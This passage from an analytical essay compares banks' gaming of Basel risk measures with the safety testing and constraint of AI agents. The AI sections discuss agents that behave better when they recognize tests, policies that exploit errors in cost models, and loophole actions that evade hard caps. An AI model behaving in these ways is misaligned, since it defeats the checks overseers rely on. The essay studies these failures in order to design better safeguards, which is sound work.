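| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The test runs must be independent and representative of real use. Three thousand variations on ten tasks may provide little more evidence than ten runs if the agent fails either every variation of a task or none of them. An agent that recognizes tests and behaves better in them can also pass every run without being safe in real use.

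### Why a new policy needs a new test

A clean record applies only to the policy that produced it. Suppose 3,000 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, and the developer then trains the agent further, so that it acts differently in 1% of runs. All of those runs could now fail, so the earlier test rules out only a failure rate above 1.1%. More generally, if behavior changes in a share δ of runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises by δ. This is a worst case, but changes from further training are more likely than random ones to exploit an error in the cost model.

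Repeating all 3,000 runs after every update would restore the original guarantee. A developer who can run both versions on the same tasks can instead examine only the runs where the versions act differently. If 30 randomly chosen runs of this kind are harmless, the developer can rule out a failure rate above 10% among all such runs. Since these make up 1% of all runs, they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so its limit is about 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence. Finding 30 such runs takes about 3,000 pairs of runs, but people have to check only those 30 for harm.

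Developers also have to avoid choosing a version because it passed. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which fails once in 1,000 runs on average, and test each on 1,000 runs. Each version has a 37% chance of having no failures, so at least one of the 20 almost certainly will have none. If the developers release that version, its record is no evidence that it is safer than the others. They need to test it again on new runs, and if it fails, they can't simply retest the other versions until one passes.

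## Stressed VaR and later redesigns of the measure

Backtesting exposes a bad risk model only after losses have begun. After the 2007–2009 crisis, the Basel Committee also changed what the models had to measure. It made a quick repair in 2009, known as Basel 2.5, and published a full replacement in 2016, which it amended in 2019. The changes made several kinds of gaming harder, but some also gave banks new ways to game the measure.

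### Adding a past crisis to the calculation

VaR falls when markets are calm. If volatility halves, so does VaR, and a desk can double its positions without exceeding its limit or needing more capital. Its positions are then largest just before volatility returns, even if nobody intended to game the measure.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011), the updated text of Basel 2.5, deals with this through stressed VaR. The bank takes its current portfolio and calculates a ten-day 99% VaR using data from twelve continuous months of severe stress, such as 2007–2008. The supervisor has to approve the period, and the bank repeats the calculation at least weekly. Ordinary VaR stays in the formula, so required capital becomes

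max(VaR, m₁ × average VaR) + max(stressed VaR, m₂ × average stressed VaR).

The averages cover sixty business days, and both multipliers are at least three. The table shows the effect for a bank whose positions stay the same.

| Market | VaR | Stressed VaR | Capital under the 1996 rule | Capital under Basel 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $100 million | $260 million | $300 million | $1,080 million |
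| Volatility halves | $50 million | $260 million | $150 million | $930 million |
| A crisis like the stress period | $260 million | $260 million | $780 million | $1,560 million |

If volatility halved, a bank with just enough capital for a normal market could double its positions under the 1996 rule but increase them by only 16% under Basel 2.5. Basel 2.5's capital requirement also rises less in a crisis, by 44% instead of 160%, so fewer banks have to sell during the crisis. A risk limit on stressed VaR alone would not loosen in calm markets.

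*Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2009) collected data from 43 banks and found that stressed VaR was on average 2.6 times ordinary VaR. The ratio ranged from about 0.7 to 7, and most banks used an ordinary VaR from the end of 2006, when markets were calm. Stressed VaR raised capital for market risk by 111% on average. With the other new charges, the average increase was 224%, but a few very large increases pulled it up, and the median was 102%. Total required capital rose by only 11.5% on average and 3.2% at the median bank, because trading was a small part of most banks' business.

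Basel 2.5 also made exceptions more expensive, because the penalty now raises both multipliers. A fifth exception increases the required capital of the bank in the table by $144 million instead of $40 million. But supervisors count exceptions only to ordinary VaR, because nobody can compare a hypothetical loss in 2008 conditions with an actual trading result. Understating only stressed VaR therefore produces no exceptions.

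### Default and complex credit

A ten-day VaR largely misses default risk, because any one company is unlikely to default in a given ten days. A desk could therefore earn high interest on risky bonds while reporting little risk. Basel 2.5 added an incremental risk charge for losses from defaults and rating downgrades, which banks calculated with their own models. The Basel Committee later found that it had given banks so much freedom in building these models that their charges differed without good reason.

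For most securitizations, including CDOs, the Committee no longer let banks use models to set the main charge. The simplest version of the rules sets a fixed percentage based on credit rating. A AAA-rated security requires capital of 1.6% of its value, or 3.2% if it repackages other securitizations, as the super senior positions at UBS mostly did. A security that repackages other securitizations and is rated BB requires 52%.

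Under this rule, UBS could not have treated its positions as free of risk. But the 3.2% charge on $50 billion of positions would have been $1.6 billion, and UBS lost $21.7 billion on them. The charge also relies on the rating agencies, which had made the same mistake as the bank. Because the charge is the same for every AAA position, a bank has a reason to buy the ones with the highest yields, which are probably the ones that the agencies have overrated.

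As an exception, the Committee let banks use the comprehensive risk measure for certain corporate credit products with liquid markets. The modeled charge had to be at least 8% of the charge under the standard formula. JPMorgan's staff disputed the measure and looked for the way to divide positions that would minimize the total charge.

### When the next crisis is different

Stressed VaR cannot correct for an exposure that the model omits, because the model shows no loss on that exposure in any year's data. Basel 2.5 therefore required banks that used a factor in pricing but left it out of VaR to justify the omission to their supervisors. This requirement does not help if the bank's pricing system also omits the risk.

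The stress period can also lack the kind of loss that comes next. If the rule had existed in 2006, UBS might have used data from 1998 or 2001–2002. AAA-rated mortgage securities had not collapsed in either period, so UBS's super senior positions could still have had a stressed VaR close to zero.

Traders will also tend to favor positions that did well in the chosen crisis. Suppose a bank holds $100 million in shares with a daily volatility of 3% in the stress period, which gives a ten-day stressed VaR of about $22.1 million. It then buys $200 million of government bonds with a daily volatility of 1%. If the correlation between bonds and shares in the stress period was −0.4, stressed VaR falls to $21.1 million, so the bank has added a large position and reduced its required capital. If the correlation in the next crisis is 0.4, the VaR in that crisis is $31.0 million, 47% more than the bank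 reported. Shares and government bonds fell together in 2022, when inflation pushed up interest rates.

A bank may also have several defensible stress periods to choose from. The Committee's newer rules narrow the choice by requiring the bank to look back to at least 2007 and use the period that was worst for its current portfolio.

### Expected shortfall and the newer trading-book rules

The newer rules came out of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) acknowledges that VaR and stressed VaR ignored losses with a probability below 1%, which encouraged banks to take on such risks. The rules replace both with a single expected shortfall measure at the 97.5% confidence level, based on a period of stress.

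If losses follow a normal distribution, this change makes almost no difference, because the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. For the position that loses $100 million with probability 0.9%, however, the measured risk rises from zero to $36 million. The change is useful because it barely affects ordinary portfolios but raises the charge on those built to exploit the old measure. Armstrong and Brigo's theorem shows that it doesn't stop every such strategy.

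The other main changes concern risks that are hard to sell, hedge or measure.

VaR assumed that a bank could exit any position within ten days. The new rules set horizons from 10 to 120 trading days, depending on the type of risk. Since risk grows roughly with the square root of time, a 40-day horizon doubles the charge compared with ten days, and a 120-day horizon multiplies it by about 3.5. This makes illiquid positions less useful for hiding risk. But the prescribed horizon doesn't depend on the size of the position, and JPMorgan's credit portfolio was hard to sell mainly because it was so large.

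**Less credit for diversification.** Banks calculate expected shortfall once for the whole portfolio and once for each class of risk separately, then average the first figure with the sum of the others. In the example with shares and bonds, the separate figures are about $22.1 million and $14.7 million, and the combined figure is $21.1 million. The charge is based on

(21.1 + 22.1 + 14.7) / 2 ≈ $28.9 million.

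Buying the bonds now increases the charge by almost $7 million instead of reducing it. The charge is also much closer to the $31.0 million the bank would need if the correlation reversed.

**Charges for risks with too little data.** A bank can include a risk in its model only if it has enough real prices, for instance at least four in every 90 days or 100 in a year. Otherwise it has to run a separate stress test and hold capital against the result. A bank can therefore no longer fill a gap in its data with a convenient guess, though it might be able to arrange a few trades to qualify. The charge was much larger than the Committee had expected, and the Committee estimated that its 2019 amendments would cut the charge by 60%.

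Supervisors used to approve or reject a model for the whole bank. They found it hard to withdraw approval because the bank would then have to use the standard formula, which was so crude that its required capital could suddenly jump. Supervisors can now reject one desk's model if it fails its backtests or the profit-and-loss attribution test, and the desk must then use an improved standard formula. The threat of rejection is more credible now because carrying it out has a smaller effect on the bank.

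Desk-level approval also lets banks choose which desks to put forward for models. Suppose the model and the standard formula each overstate or understate a desk's risk by 20%, independently and with equal probability. A bank that always uses the lower figure will underreport its risk by 10% on average, although both measures are right on average.

The new rules also limit moves between a bank's trading book and its banking book, which holds ordinary loans and has different capital rules. If moving an instrument lowers the capital charge, the bank must continue to hold the difference as a fixed additional requirement. This removes the immediate gain from the move. The rule would not have covered JPMorgan's attempt to divide its credit positions favorably, because both groups of positions were in the trading book.

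Data from 37 banks suggest that the 2019 version would raise market risk from 4.4% to 5.3% of total risk-weighted assets, compared with 7.2% under the original 2016 version. If other risk-weighted assets stay the same, market risk capital would rise by about 22% under the 2019 version and 69% under the 2016 version, so the amendments removed about two-thirds of the increase.

### Estimation error and backtesting

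Danielsson and Zhou agree that expected shortfall is harder to manipulate than VaR, but they doubt that it measures risk better in practice. They used returns on American shares from 1926 to 2014 to estimate how precise both measures are. With 300 days of data, an estimated 99% VaR of $100 million had a 99% confidence interval from $65 million to $149 million. Even with 5,000 days, or about 20 years, the interval ran from $84 million to $120 million.

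Expected shortfall is an average of a few extreme losses, so one unusual day can change it considerably. For large samples, Danielsson and Zhou derive the variance of a 97.5% expected-shortfall estimate, relative to that of a 99% VaR estimate, as

4(α − 1) / (5(α − 2)),

with each estimate taken as a share of its true value. The tail index α is lower when extreme losses are more common. Expected shortfall is less precise whenever α is below 6. The average for the shares in their data was 3.31, which makes its standard error about 19% larger.

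Their objection about backtesting is more serious. A day's loss either exceeds the VaR forecast or doesn't, so supervisors can count the exceptions. An expected-shortfall forecast is harder to test because it predicts the average size of losses that occur on about six days a year. The Basel rules avoid this difficulty by using expected shortfall to set capital but counting exceptions to VaR. Nobody directly tests the figure that determines capital, and a bank could get both VaR thresholds right while badly understating the losses beyond them.

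Danielsson and Zhou also argue that backtesting encourages banks to take on tail risk. When extreme losses are common, the number of exceptions rises more slowly as a bank lowers its reported VaR. A bank that accepts an 80% chance of staying in the green zone, instead of the 89% chance it would have with an accurate model, can understate VaR by about 7% if α is 3, but by only 3% if α is 7, where extreme losses are rarer. They also report that a bank can typically understate VaR by at least 5% without reducing its chance of staying in the green zone. That result seems to come from their use of a normal approximation, because any understatement lowers the chance when it is calculated exactly.

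Their remedy is to estimate the 90% expected shortfall, for which there is more data, and multiply it by 1.5 to approximate a 99% VaR. In simulations with 300 days of data and α at 3, this narrowed the range of likely estimates from 0.64–2.16 times the true value to 0.69–1.46 times. But the multiplier relies on the usual ratio between extreme and moderate losses, which a trader can change with options. For the position that loses $100 million with probability 0.9%, the method gives $13.5 million, compared with a 97.5% expected shortfall of $36 million. The method is therefore a weaker limit on a bank that seeks out rare losses, even though it estimates an honest bank's risk more precisely. Since a limit has to work for both kinds of bank, the Committee's choice of expected shortfall seems right despite the loss of precision.

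Danielsson and Zhou also recommend using several measures and keeping traders from learning too much about how the bank checks them. For this reason, they oppose requiring banks to use the same model for capital and for internal limits. But in the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, a letter to American regulators, Senator Carl Levin questioned whether banks should have different VaR models for different purposes, since this complicates oversight. Levin, who led the Senate investigation into JPMorgan, wanted more standardized models. Both concerns are reasonable, and a bank could meet them by keeping two models and reporting both results to its supervisor every day.

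### The leverage ratio and the floor on modeled capital

Regulators also introduced limits that depend less on banks' estimates. The leverage ratio requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, whatever the risk, so a bank can't lower the requirement by claiming that its assets are safe. Danielsson and Zhou mention a 2008 proposal by Jürg Blum to use such a ratio where supervisors can't tell which banks are reporting their risk dishonestly.

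A bank bound by the leverage ratio can gain by swapping assets for riskier ones of the same size. Suppose a bank has $30 billion of capital and $1 trillion of assets, exactly what the leverage ratio allows. Its risk-weighted assets are $300 billion, which require only $24 billion of capital at 8%. The bank can replace $100 billion of government bonds, with a risk weight of zero, with loans weighted at 75%, and its leverage ratio stays the same. If the loans pay two percentage points more, it earns an extra $2 billion a year.

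The risk-weighted rule stops the bank at this point, because the capital it requires has also reached $30 billion. The two limits work better together than either does alone. To get around both, a bank must either stay within the leverage limit and hold assets whose measured risk is too low, or reduce its reported size, as Lehman did with Repo 105.

The output floor limits how much a bank can save by using its own models. Once fully in force, it sets a bank's risk-weighted assets at

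max(total from the bank's models, 72.5% of the total from standard formulas).

The floor removes the reward for understating risk only when a bank's modeled total is below it, because lowering an estimate then saves no capital. A bank whose accurate models give the same total as the standard formulas can still save capital by understating its risk by up to 27.5%.

A binding floor also makes safe borrowers less attractive. Suppose the standard formula gives two groups of companies a risk weight of 100%, while an accurate model gives 40% to the safer group and 70% to the riskier one. The table shows the capital a bank needs for $100 billion of loans to each.

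| Borrowers | Capital under the model alone | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | $3.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Riskier | $5.6 billion | $5.8 billion |

Without the floor, the bank must hold $2.4 billion more capital if it chooses the riskier group. The floor makes the requirement the same for both groups, and the riskier borrowers pay more interest. The floor can still be justified, but how strict it should be depends on whether regulators expect more harm from models that understate risk or from formulas that treat different risks alike.

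### Adoption by late 2026

Ten years after the Basel Committee published its new trading-book rules, Canada and Japan use them to set capital, but the EU, the UK and the US still do not.

| Jurisdiction | Planned start | Main departures or open questions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | January 1, 2027 | A multiplier offsets increases in capital through 2029 |
| UK | 2027 for the standard formula, 2028 for internal models | Internal models start a year later |
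| US | Not settled | The March 2026 proposal departs from the Basel rules |

The EU had already postponed the rules twice, and the law did not allow a third delay. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) instead weakens them for three years, provided that the European Parliament and the Council don't object. It reduces the data required before a bank may model a risk. Banks will still run the attribution test, but failing it won't affect their capital. The Commission argues that some desks fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models and that other jurisdictions have made similar changes.

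The multiplier matters more for gaming. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026), a bank will set it so that its requirement under the new rules, after the output floor, falls to the level under the old ones. If the old rules require $100 million and the new ones $130 million, the multiplier is about 0.77. Suppose the bank then adds tail risk that raises the new figure to $200 million but leaves the old one at $100 million. Its requirement rises to about $154 million, but only until the bank next recalibrates the multiplier, which it does every three months. The multiplier then falls to 0.5, and the requirement returns to $100 million.

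A bank that uses the multiplier will therefore hold about as much capital as the old measure requires, and tail risks that the old measure missed will add little to its capital requirement until 2030. The Commission's aim of protecting European banks from competitors under looser rules is legitimate. A multiplier fixed once at the start would have given the banks similar relief and still required them to hold more capital for any tail risk they added later.

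The Federal Reserve Board has scheduled a vote on final capital rules for December 10, 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). American regulators have rejected the output floor, which has left the EU with difficult decisions about its own (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe’s next chore*). France's regulator wants permanent changes to the EU's floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*).

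Banks may also make little use of the new models. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's temporary relief has done little to encourage their use. Risk managers expect even a further reform to increase use only slightly, and only on certain desks, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). If so, the standard formula will set most trading capital, and banks will have more reason to look for positions for which it requires too little capital than to adjust their models.

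Because adoption has been slow, there is no long record from the largest markets showing whether the new rules reduce gaming. The case for them rests mostly on theory, calculations like those above, and the failures of the measures they replace.

### Counterparts for AI agents

**Costs assessed under stress.** A developer can apply a budget to an agent's cost in difficult conditions as well as in typical ones. The constraint becomes

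max over conditions j of Ĉⱼ(π) ≤ d,

where Ĉⱼ(π) is the measured cost of policy π in conditions j. Suppose a warehouse robot may have 10 collisions a day. In a quiet month, driving fast causes only five, so the ordinary budget doesn't bind and training favors speed. In a simulation of the busiest week on record, the same policy causes 20 collisions and fails.

Stress tests are harder to build for agents than for banks. A bank can apply the price changes of 2008 to its current portfolio and get a reasonable estimate of its losses. A recording of a busy warehouse is less useful for testing a faster robot, because people would have moved differently around it. The developer needs a simulator that predicts their reactions.

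The tested method closest to stressed VaR is MICE, Gao and colleagues' correction based on a memory of past harm. It reduced violations in simulation, but like stressed VaR it depends on future harm resembling past harm. Adding a fixed amount to every cost, which roughly corresponds to the regulators' multiplier of three, was less reliable in the same experiments.

Actions whose harm is underestimated are much harder to find when every action must pass several independent checks based on different measures. In the earlier example, an agent chooses among 20 harmful actions, each with a 16% chance of passing one check.

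| Independent checks | Chance that at least one of 20 harmful actions passes all of them | Chance that an acceptable action passes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 84% |
| 2 | 40% | 71% |
| 3 | 8% | 60% |

The benefit disappears if the checks make the same errors. Two cost models trained on the same labels will probably share many errors, so a developer would do better to combine different kinds of measures, such as a learned model, a physical sensor and a count of complaints. The two cost critics that Gao and colleagues tested together were very similar, so there is little evidence on how well such combinations work.

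A developer can also follow Danielsson and Zhou's advice by keeping one measure out of training and using it only to check the finished agent. This is harder for bank regulators, who usually have to publish their rules. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) has made its annual stress test more transparent, which improves accountability but may help banks build portfolios that pass. Keeping a measure out of training stops being useful if the developer retrains the agent until it passes that measure.

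A crude hard limit, such as a cap on how many records an agent can delete or how much money it can spend, works like a leverage ratio. It needs no estimate of harm, so errors in estimating harm can't loosen it. But a cap of ten deleted files gives an agent no reason to spare the most important ones, and the agent may find a single command that removes a whole folder but counts as one deletion. The developer still needs to estimate harm to distinguish between actions within the cap.

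Software isolation, one such limit, held in Anthropic's recent tests except where staff had set it up incorrectly. This supports using hard limits and checking that they cover what their designers think they cover.

**Resetting the budget when its measure changes.** The Basel text already says that trading limits should relate to a bank's risk model "in a manner that is consistent over time." JPMorgan's unchanged $95 million limit did not meet that standard in 2012. The bank could have converted the limit to $47.5 million, or it could have copied the rule for moves between books and added the initial difference of $66 million to every later VaR figure.

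Both methods would have shown a large breach by April 6, when VaR was $68 million under the new model and $192 million under the old one. The traders would have had to cut their positions by a different amount under each method, assuming VaR falls in proportion to position size.

| Method | Cut needed to comply on April 6 |
|---|---|
| Keep the old model and its $95 million limit | 51% |
| Convert the limit to $47.5 million | 30% |
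| Add $66 million to each new VaR figure | 57% |

The fixed addition comes closer to the old result than the converted limit does. But it doesn't shrink when the traders cut their risk, so even a very small portfolio would use up most of the limit.

Han's experiment with cubed scores tested an unchanged budget but not a converted one. A developer could test a converted budget by scoring the same answers with both versions and setting the new budget to match the old one. Retraining the model would then show whether the match holds once the model optimizes against the new scores.
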